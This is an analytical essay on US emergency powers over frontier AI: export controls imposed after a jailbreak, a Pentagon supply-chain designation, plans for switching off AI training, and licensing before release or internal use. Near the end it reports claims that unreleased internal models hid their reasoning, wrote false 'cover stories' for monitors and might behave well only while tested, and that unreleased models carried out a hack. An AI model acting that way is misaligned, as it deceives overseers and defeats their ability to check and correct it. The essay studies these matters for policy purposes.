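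The government and Anthropic give different accounts of what came next. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, said officials warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that Anthropic never refused a fix and that nobody had given it details. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that has heard only a verbal description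 of a problem may well look obstinate to officials who think they have proof.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The requirement applied "until further notice" and was backed by criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer who sued over the order. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

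Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It objected that the order did not follow the fair, transparent statutory process it wants for blocking unsafe releases. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

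### A fast order on weak legal ground

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate export rule lets it privately inform a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent such notices, called "is informed" letters, to control chip exports to China, but a letter that barred every foreigner in the world from a product was unprecedented.

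Mayer Brown's lawyers also doubt that using a model counts as exporting it. Commerce told industry in three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, not the model. A bill now before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think Commerce lacks that power.

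A court might well have struck the order down, but none had time to. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026) and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic complied and negotiated. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason to do the same, so an order can last for weeks even if its legal basis would fail in court.

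The order was also imprecise. It took a defensive tool away from American security teams, who were never its target, and left other models with the same worrying capability available. When Anthropic tested a range of models, all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If officials were worried about Chinese military intelligence, the order withheld nothing that the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. However, these are the company's own tests, and emergency powers exist so that officials can act before testing is done when, as on 12 June, nobody can be sure that the same trick won't unlock something worse.

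People outside the department could check very little about the decision, which is harder to defend. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including the emergency-bill sponsors Lieu and Obernolte, asked Lutnick for his evidence, his criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't need sign-off from other departments and that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. His answer seems to cover the military intelligence rule but not section 4817.

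No one published a test for ending the order, either. Sacks had said on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, but the company ended up giving much more, including early access for government testers and computing power for their research. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's final letter lets Commerce reimpose the controls if "circumstances change", with no criteria and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Many safety advocates would like government testers to have early access, but here the testers got it through a private deal that binds one company, and neither side has fully disclosed the terms.

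### The Department of War dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for hostile suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

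In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in another post and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Agencies began cutting off access that day. The four-page memorandum containing the government's reasons is dated 2 March, after both posts. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation letter, the memorandum's author emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here."

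Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, six months after the posts. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had broken the supply chain statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door during an operation.

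But the department had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second statute, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling too.

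### Who holds the power

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate AI, but deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their programme. AI governance writers long favoured such powers because a runaway system or an engineered plague would call for quick executive action. Winter and Bullock worry that a government could also use these powers to entrench itself or punish its enemies, and give the Department of War dispute as their example. The example is awkward because a well-meaning government might need the measures Hegseth took or threatened in a real emergency, and motives are much harder to define in a statute than acts.

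Just Security reports speculation that Commerce singled Anthropic out in June because of the February quarrel. Comparable models stayed online, which fits that suspicion. But OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers that same month at the government's request, so Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure, and Lutnick lifted the controls fairly quickly. The evidence doesn't settle whether Commerce was retaliating. That uncertainty is itself harmful, because a rival that can't tell a sincere order from a vindictive one may avoid criticizing the government.

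It is more dangerous for officials to control who uses a model and how than to punish the company that made it. Hegseth also threatened to take the model and use it without the company's limits. In his partial reprieve of 26 June, Lutnick named the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If a model were far beyond human ability, control of such a list would give one official extraordinary power.

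The usual reply is that a government without suitable powers will improvise with worse ones. Winter and Bullock compare an unprepared government to a student pulling an all-nighter before an exam, and expect its rules to be harsher and less competent. The events of June support this view. Commerce responded to a concern about hacking with an order about nationality, because the law it had available was about exports.

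But this reply gives only limited support for a stop order. Winter and Bullock use it to argue for better information and skilled staff, which are hard to misuse, rather than for stronger orders. A new power also keeps the government from improvising with old ones only if it replaces them. The FRONTIER Act would replace export controls for this purpose but leave the supply chain statutes unchanged, so it would probably have improved what happened in June and made no difference in February.

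### Testing the safeguards against the two cases

Supporters of emergency powers usually propose limiting them with narrow triggers, expiry dates, fast court review and reports to Congress. If Anthropic's tests are right, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic harm would probably have ruled out the June order. But a narrow trigger works only if judges enforce it. The statute that Lin applied covers only the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, but Hegseth used it in a contract dispute with an American supplier. The appeals court then accepted a similar charge under the second statute.

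An expiry date would have made no difference in June, because the order lasted only 18 days, but it might have mattered in the spring. If the designation of 3 March had lapsed after 45 days, Hegseth would have needed a new finding on 17 April that the company was a threat. That would have been embarrassing, because Amodei and senior White House officials had what the court record calls "productive and constructive" talks that day about working together on Mythos.

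The appeals court expedited Anthropic's case but still took 200 days from petition to judgment. It refused to suspend the designation in the meantime because it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on one side and an active military conflict on the other. Court review could also come too late under the FRONTIER Act, because an 18-day stop would end before most challenges could reach a court. Advocates could ask for a deadline, say ten days, for a judge to rule on a provisional order.

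Reports to Congress look like the weakest measure. The first supply chain statute already required Hegseth to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was available, and to notify the relevant committees. The letters he sent them did not describe what else he had considered, but the designation stood until a court intervened. A report would be more effective if the order lapsed automatically whenever the evidence was missing.

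Winter and Bullock prefer a different protection, a ban on government use of AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. The ban would limit what officials could do with a seized model, but someone would first have to develop reliable tests of whether a system refuses such orders.

### Abuse in a sudden or a gradual takeoff

A gradual takeoff gives officials more time to abuse the power. If the risk of a serious abuse were 5% a year, an invented figure, the chance of at least one would be about 40% over ten years and 2.5% over six months. Threats could also become routine. Sharing models before release is supposed to be voluntary under the June executive order, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't do it. After ten years of such threats, officials might control releases without issuing an order, leaving courts with nothing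 to review.

Abuse would be harder to undo in a sudden takeoff. A 200-day court case would outlast a six-month takeoff, and there might be no election before the takeoff ended. Judges who deferred to the Pentagon during a military conflict would probably defer more in an AI emergency, especially a real one. The government might also end up with the most capable AI and nearly unlimited capacity for surveillance, a danger that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raises about advanced AI in general. On the invented figures, abuse in the sudden case would have to be sixteen times as harmful as in the gradual case to make the two risks equal. The difference seems larger than that if abuse means lost contracts in the gradual case and a government that nobody can remove in the sudden one. The sudden case therefore looks more dangerous, although abuse is less likely in it.

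It is also the case in which a stop order is most valuable, so separating the power to stop a model from the power to take it would be better than refusing the stop power altogether. A bill could forbid the Secretary to compel a developer to hand over a stopped model or to choose who keeps access, and could make every stop order apply to government agencies too. The drawback is that officials might want the model to defend against an attack. A government could also still favour one company by stopping its rivals, unless an order aimed at a dangerous capability had to cover every model known to have it. However, these limits would apply from the first hour, without waiting for a judge.

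## If the order came, could the systems be switched off?

One company can switch off a public service within hours, as Anthropic did when the Commerce Department's order arrived in June. Nobody has tried anything larger. To stop AI training across a country, officials would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. To stop it in rival countries as well, each government would need some way to check on the others. A company could probably build its share of this shutdown capacity in months, but a country would need years.

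### One model at one company

In June Anthropic only had to refuse customers' requests. Under an order against internal deployment, the developer would have to find every copy of the model, including those in cloud companies' data centres, and stop the training runs and experiments that use them.

Most of the preparation for this is routine. Someone has to keep a current record of where each copy runs. Officials need a phone number that a competent person answers at any hour, and that person needs the authority to end a very expensive training run without consulting the chief executive. The cloud companies need their own instructions for cutting the power or the network if the developer can't or won't act. Everyone also has to practise, because otherwise nobody will notice that a contact list is out of date until they need it. A willing company could probably do all this within a year, though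 that is a guess.

There is little public planning for how to switch the systems off. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions for others to answer, and several cover the basics: what the chain of command for a domestic shutdown would look like, what emergency plan a developer and the government should share, and whether a data centre can be shut off in several independent ways. Another is how to keep failures from spreading through stock markets and power grids, which matters because a stop order would cut off everyone who had come to depend on the model. A drill would show who those people are and whether an older model could fill in.

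Drills don't help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls the copies. An order can reach only the companies and data centres that still run the model.

### Building the switch before deciding to use it

Barnett and Scher, of the technical governance team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with today's understanding. They want a worldwide halt that might last decades, but they accept that governments don't agree. So their main request is that governments build an "Off Switch" now, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt, and decide later whether to use it.

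They compare four ways the world might go, and rate the danger in each.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them together | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | Washington races to build superhuman AI and control it alone | High | Low | High | High |
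| Light-Touch | Companies go on developing AI with little interference | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival powers keep AI slow by threatening each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements. The top row describes a halt that the major powers have agreed to. If one of those powers later abandoned the halt, the rating for war would presumably be much worse.

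The argument for the switch doesn't depend on the ratings. A senator who finds talk of extinction silly may still want the government to be able to stop a model that helps terrorists, and the same records and inspectors would serve both purposes. Barnett and Scher suggest several levels of switch, from a narrow stop to a long worldwide one, with a US-only version as a possible minimum. The drawback is that once stopping is easy and practised, a government will be readier to do it, for good reasons or bad ones. To prevent abuse, they propose putting the switch under several countries with equal obligations, but that protects nobody while the only working version is American.

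### A whole country

To stop companies from training new models while letting hospitals and banks keep using existing ones, the US government would need to find the chips and tell training apart from *inference*, the running of a finished model. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* proposes a measure for each task. It is a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of AI development.

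Marsh wants a registry of the location and owner of every AI chip above some level of performance. In the United States, he thinks the government could probably demand this information under the Defense Production Act. Intelligence agencies could start locating chips abroad without anyone's permission, because large data centres can be detected by their size and heat. Chips are convenient to count because advanced training needs thousands of them and few companies make them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, lists the amount and location of computing power, and its division between training and inference, among the things inspectors could verify today or soon.

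Marsh's other measure is a tested kit for refitting data centres so that they can run models from an approved list but can't train new ones. He argues that AI companies will be very powerful by the time a government needs to stop training, and that they will fight the order if the only way to enforce it is to unplug their chips, because they would lose their main income. He wants public money for working designs, then trials in small data centres, then a rule that new data centres must be able to install the kit quickly. He also wants an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

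One way to build such a kit is to slow the connections between chips, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, explained to Lawfare in August. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on one model and must keep sending each other their corrections to it. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, a full set of corrections is a terabyte. Through a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, it would take about 28 hours to send, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. A page of text is a few kilobytes and would pass in an instant, so users would hardly notice. (Video would be harder.)

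Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken this limit, so inspectors would want a further check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published by MIRI, relies mainly on network taps, devices that record the traffic between machines. The data centre commits to a record of what it computed, and inspectors rerun a random sample. The sample can be tiny. If inspectors check one computation in a thousand and a cheat has falsified 5,000 of them, the chance that they miss them all is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or less than 1%.

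After a refit of this kind, approved models could still write code and propose experiments, so AI research would continue. But nobody could train the successors those models designed, so the loop that might drive a sudden takeoff would stop at the current generation. Officials could also stop a dangerous model everywhere by removing it from the approved list.

A country that stops alone can't stop for long. Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months, so a US halt that lasted much longer would give China the lead. He also thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so the halt might last somewhat longer in practice. Barnett and Scher would use the time to negotiate, and they think the sacrifice involved in an American halt would help persuade others that the fear was sincere.

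### A deal between rivals

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the fuller plan that Marsh's post had promised. It describes a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls the deal Plan A and stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

Plan A is written as a story because its writers believe in *scenario scrutiny*, which means testing a proposal by writing out, step by step, a plausible future in which it helps. Kokotajlo says many plans fail this test because somebody finally has to describe what happens next. Writers can cheat by making everyone behave well. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the rule was that America could be wise but every other country had to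 follow its own interests. In the story, China accepts the deal partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises how the two sides check on each other. In 2029 the owners of large data centres, and the factories that supply them, publish their big purchases and sales. The first declarations cover companies with more than the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about $100 million of hardware. Within a year the threshold falls to about 2,800. Each side sends inspectors to the other's sites, analysts search satellite images for what the records miss, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports hidden chips. By the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power.

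Meanwhile all new training stops. Existing models keep running, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training a new one. From 2030 research resumes in the open. New chips go only to data centres that auditors from several countries monitor, and the companies publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. AI improves slowly until 2035, when it matches top human experts in every field. Then development pauses for several years of safety research.

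The deal comes in 2029, but Hamamoto reports that the one-page summary added in September lists chip tracking and verification research among the steps for governments to take now. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology is one to two years from being ready. If nobody starts on it until the deal is signed, the training pause will have to rely on inspectors and paperwork alone for that long, while companies lose money and each government wonders what the other is hiding. Marsh adds that delay makes the job bigger, because China makes more of its own chips each year and there are more chips to find everywhere.

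The hardware is cheap by industry standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the starting cost at less than $10 billion and say the hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

If Plan A worked, it would turn a sudden takeoff into a gradual one. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, estimates that getting from AI that automates coding to AI that could seize control would take about a year in an all-out race and about six years under Plan A. He puts the chance of avoiding such a seizure at 25% in the race and 72% under the plan, and describes all these numbers as rough guesses. Five co-authors put the odds that anything like the plan will happen at between 3% and 15%, and all five thought the race more likely. Kokotajlo had raised his figure to 18% by August, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

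### What if the deal breaks down?

The most damaging criticism comes from Tom Davidson, who commented on a draft. He points out in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the deal holds back AI software while the world keeps building data centres. There would be about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with all that hardware already built.

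Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing makes an uncontrolled takeoff about five times faster. At that rate, a takeoff that would last a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure, roughly threefold, which would mean 40 days in 2033 and four and a half days in 2040. At the faster end, even the emergency orders that Congress is considering might come too late.

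How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion was coming anyway and would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one is hardly worse. But without the deal, AI self-improvement might have stalled in 2030 because researchers ran short of chips for experiments, and takeoff would have been gradual. In that case the deal would have supplied the missing chips, and its breakdown could cause the sudden takeoff it was meant to prevent.

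How reliable a deal must be to be worth signing depends on how people estimate the risks, as some invented figures show. Suppose a pessimist thinks the risk of catastrophe is 75% without a deal, 30% if a deal holds and 90% if it breaks down. For the pessimist, the deal is worth signing unless it is more than 75% likely to break down. An optimist who expects self-improvement to stall might put the same three risks at 10%, 3% and 40%, which would make even a 19% chance of breakdown too high. Arms control treaties have a mixed record of lasting. Alexander notes that the START agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

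The proposed remedy is to make the new hardware easy to destroy. Each government would hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new sites in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them. If the deal failed, both sides would fall back to roughly the computing power they had at the start. The proposal's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

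Davidson doubts that it would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and destroying the hardware might also take days, while the whole takeoff could be over in a week. He worries more that leaders wouldn't use the switches. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side dares to strike first, but here the same fear would protect a country that cheated. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return, along with much of its economy. That seems right, and it is a general problem with shutdown capacity, because threatening to use a switch is a weak threat if using it would be ruinous.

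He would rather freeze the hardware and let software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could still add chips later, whereas nobody would willingly demolish data centres worth trillions. The AI Futures Project, replying to readers of the launch post, counted a similar plan, which limits computing power while algorithms advance, among about five that compete with its own. The drawback is that better algorithms leak and can't be switched off once they do.

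Other critics think the bargain itself is impossible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification can show whether each side is keeping the deal but can't settle who comes out ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. But a deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Plan A's reply is partly that both countries would be escaping a shared danger, but that argument persuades only governments that already believe in the danger.

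Nate Soares of MIRI objects from the opposite side. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as calling Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. But Soares expects it to fail because people and AIs working together on safety would settle on wrong answers, and he prefers a complete shutdown. Plan A expresses sympathy for this view but predicts that a shutdown deal would collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime.

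The complaint that chip tracking amounts to a "global panopticon" is weaker. Alexander rejects it in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The rules would apply to a handful of chip makers and to companies with thousands of specialised chips, and private individuals don't have 2,800 H100s at home.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare he now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until China signs a deal. He thinks serious domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make such a deal more likely. In August his group tentatively proposed some, including one that would let developers use a model to automate AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. In a six-month takeoff, no model trained after the start could help build the next, so the feedback loop would have to slow down. The rule requires no treaty or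 refitted data centres, but someone would still have to check what developers run internally.

### Work for the slow years

A country can't build most of this during a sudden takeoff, even with unlimited money. Suppose the United States has 20 million AI chips in about 278,000 racks of 72, a finished design for the refitting kit, and 3,000 trained installers working in crews of ten. If each crew refits four racks a day, the job takes 232 days, which is longer than a six-month takeoff. If the kit doesn't yet exist, Alexander's one to two years must be added, and officials would have to cut the power instead and face the resistance that Marsh expects.

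The refit, like the law behind a stop order, therefore has to start years ahead. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, similarly concludes that research and policy work done now would lower the cost of a later treaty and ease the security worries that might block it. But the slow years, when this work is possible, are also when a legislature has the least reason to pay for a switch it may never use.

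Marsh's rule for new data centres is probably the cheapest way around that, because it spreads the cost over buildings that companies are putting up anyway. It would also cover most chips within two years if the stock of chips doubles every year, because three quarters of the chips in use would then be less than two years old. If the rule took effect two years before the takeoff and required builders to install the kit from the start, the crews would be left with a quarter of the racks, or 58 days' work.

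## Would approval before release catch the danger?

Approval before release could catch dangers that begin when outsiders get hold of a model, such as someone using it to plan an attack. It would mostly miss the danger that could drive a sudden takeoff, because a company can put a model to work on AI research months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

Approval before release appeals to a country that can't switch off its data centres quickly, because it lets the country examine each model before anyone depends on it. But people use "licensing" for several rules that differ a lot in strength.

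### Four rules

| Rule | What the developer must do | If officials find a danger | If the tests run late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the government what is coming and what its own tests found | They can warn people, or reach for some other law | Release goes ahead |
| Access | Let government testers use the model | The same, with better evidence | Release goes ahead |
| Power to block | Usually, give access as well | They can forbid release | Release goes ahead |
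| Licence | Wait for approval | They refuse approval | The model waits |

The last column matters most when models arrive quickly. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a mandatory federal evaluation before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviewed the plan line by line and found that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if the evaluator missed its deadline. If five models arrived in one month and the agency had staff to test two, three could be released untested. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

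All four of these rules normally apply at release, which comes late. The developer first trains the model, and staff may use early versions before training ends. The company then uses the finished model internally, shares it with selected partners, and finally sells it or publishes its weights. Legislators could apply any of the rules at an earlier step. A licence to train is the earliest possible check, but there would be no model to test yet, so officials would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and how its last model behaved.

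### The US record since 2023

Licensing had powerful supporters in Washington in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in a bipartisan framework, but Congress passed neither proposal.

The Biden administration proposed only a reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Officials dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The government got access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 with the Commerce Department's AI testing office, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in spring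 2026, according to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026).

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that made early government access to models a general policy, though still a voluntary one. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get it before the public. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also rules out reading it as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

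Outsiders know little about how the review works. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability, which determines which models the scheme covers (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes how the agencies divide the work). The White House said in August that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published them in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

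One detail has become public. The framework covers only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That looks backwards, at least on safety grounds. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the check before release is the last one that can work for open models.

The same report quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement "soft compliance". She thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners in June, US officials reviewed the customers one by one. This review worked much like a licence for that model, although no statute or published test governed it.

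In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a firmer rule in the Senate. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain highly capable models that it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Hawley and Blumenthal, three years after their framework, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

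The bipartisan AI safety bill lost momentum in less than three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether they would introduce one before the November election. That day Cruz also blocked a Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models, and the White House unveiled a voluntary accord with AI companies. The vice president presented the accord as proof that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

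Later proposals were broader, but none had become law by late November. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards, and government and outside testers would check models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework has no legislative text and leaves penalties to be decided later. Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations. Anthropic's leaked draft and the outline of the SAFE AI Act followed within six weeks.

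### Sudden takeoff and the unreleased model

Suppose a developer finishes a new model on the first of each month and immediately uses it for AI research. It finishes Model A on 1 March and plans to share it with partners on 1 June. Under the June order, government testers could first see Model A on 2 May. By then Model A has helped build Model B, which has helped build Model C. The testers start two generations behind the newest model and finish three behind.

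This assumes that the company wants to release Model A and that the scheme covers it. The threshold depends on hacking ability, so a model that was brilliant at designing training runs but mediocre at hacking might never qualify for review.

Companies may also stop releasing their best models. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some staff want to stop training new ones.

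Her sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But there is public evidence for some of the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face hack, and a rule that took effect at release would not have applied to them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

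A strict release licence could make this worse. It would make selling a model slower and riskier while leaving research use unrestricted, so a developer unsure whether to release a model would have one more reason to keep it internal. The company could still earn some income. Mills describes one option, in which the company offers outsiders products for business, science and mathematics but keeps the frontier model to itself. No one has written the definition that would determine whether this counts as release.

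In a sudden takeoff, requiring a licence before release would do much less than the first sorting suggested. It could keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, which is useful however fast the takeoff is, but it would have little effect on the research loop.

### What a rule on internal use would need

If developers had to wait for a 30-day test before using each monthly generation for AI research, a takeoff of six generations would last up to twelve months instead of six. In practice it would be shorter, because staff would keep working with the previous model while they waited. The six waits would total about 180 days, roughly the whole American lead over China by Kokotajlo's estimate, so the rule would be hard to sustain in one country alone.

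A rule requiring approval before internal use has to define when that use begins. This is difficult because internal use may start with one engineer trying a half-trained version, whereas release is a public event with a date. A workable law might ignore small trials and require approval before a model directs more than a set amount of computing power, or before it works on training its successor without a person approving each experiment. A developer could split the work to stay under any such threshold, so the agency would need to see how the developer uses its computers.

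Testers also need to know what to look for. Khan points out that the field has no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and that OpenAI's plan asks CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it will measure. Cantwell's framework would add heightened review for systems capable of self-improvement that may get around safety controls. It would also make developers report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", which Roll Call describes as a model developing itself or other models without human instruction. That wording could miss many cases, such as when a researcher types "make the next model better" and agents do everything else, because a lawyer could say that a human gave the instruction.

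Even a good test may give the wrong result. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A model that recognises a test could behave well for 30 days, so testers would want records of its ordinary work inside the company as well as their own test results. They would probably have to work on the company's premises, because sending copies of the weights to a government office would create another place to steal them from.

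The number of tests is less of an obstacle. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each produced a new model every month and each test took 30 days, five teams working all year could keep up. She suggests that at this scale a government-run service might be faster and more independent than the private assessors that OpenAI wants. The agency would still have to staff five teams with people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect. Winter and Bullock say the British government gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times CAISI's funding, and they think even the British amount is far too little.

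Finally, a law on internal use must specify what happens if tests run late. If the developer could proceed once a deadline passed, the safeguard would fail when new models came fastest. But with no deadline, a slow or hostile official could hold up a company indefinitely. One compromise would be to let the agency extend a test only if it gave written reasons, which the developer could challenge within days.

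### Gradual takeoff, where the costs build up

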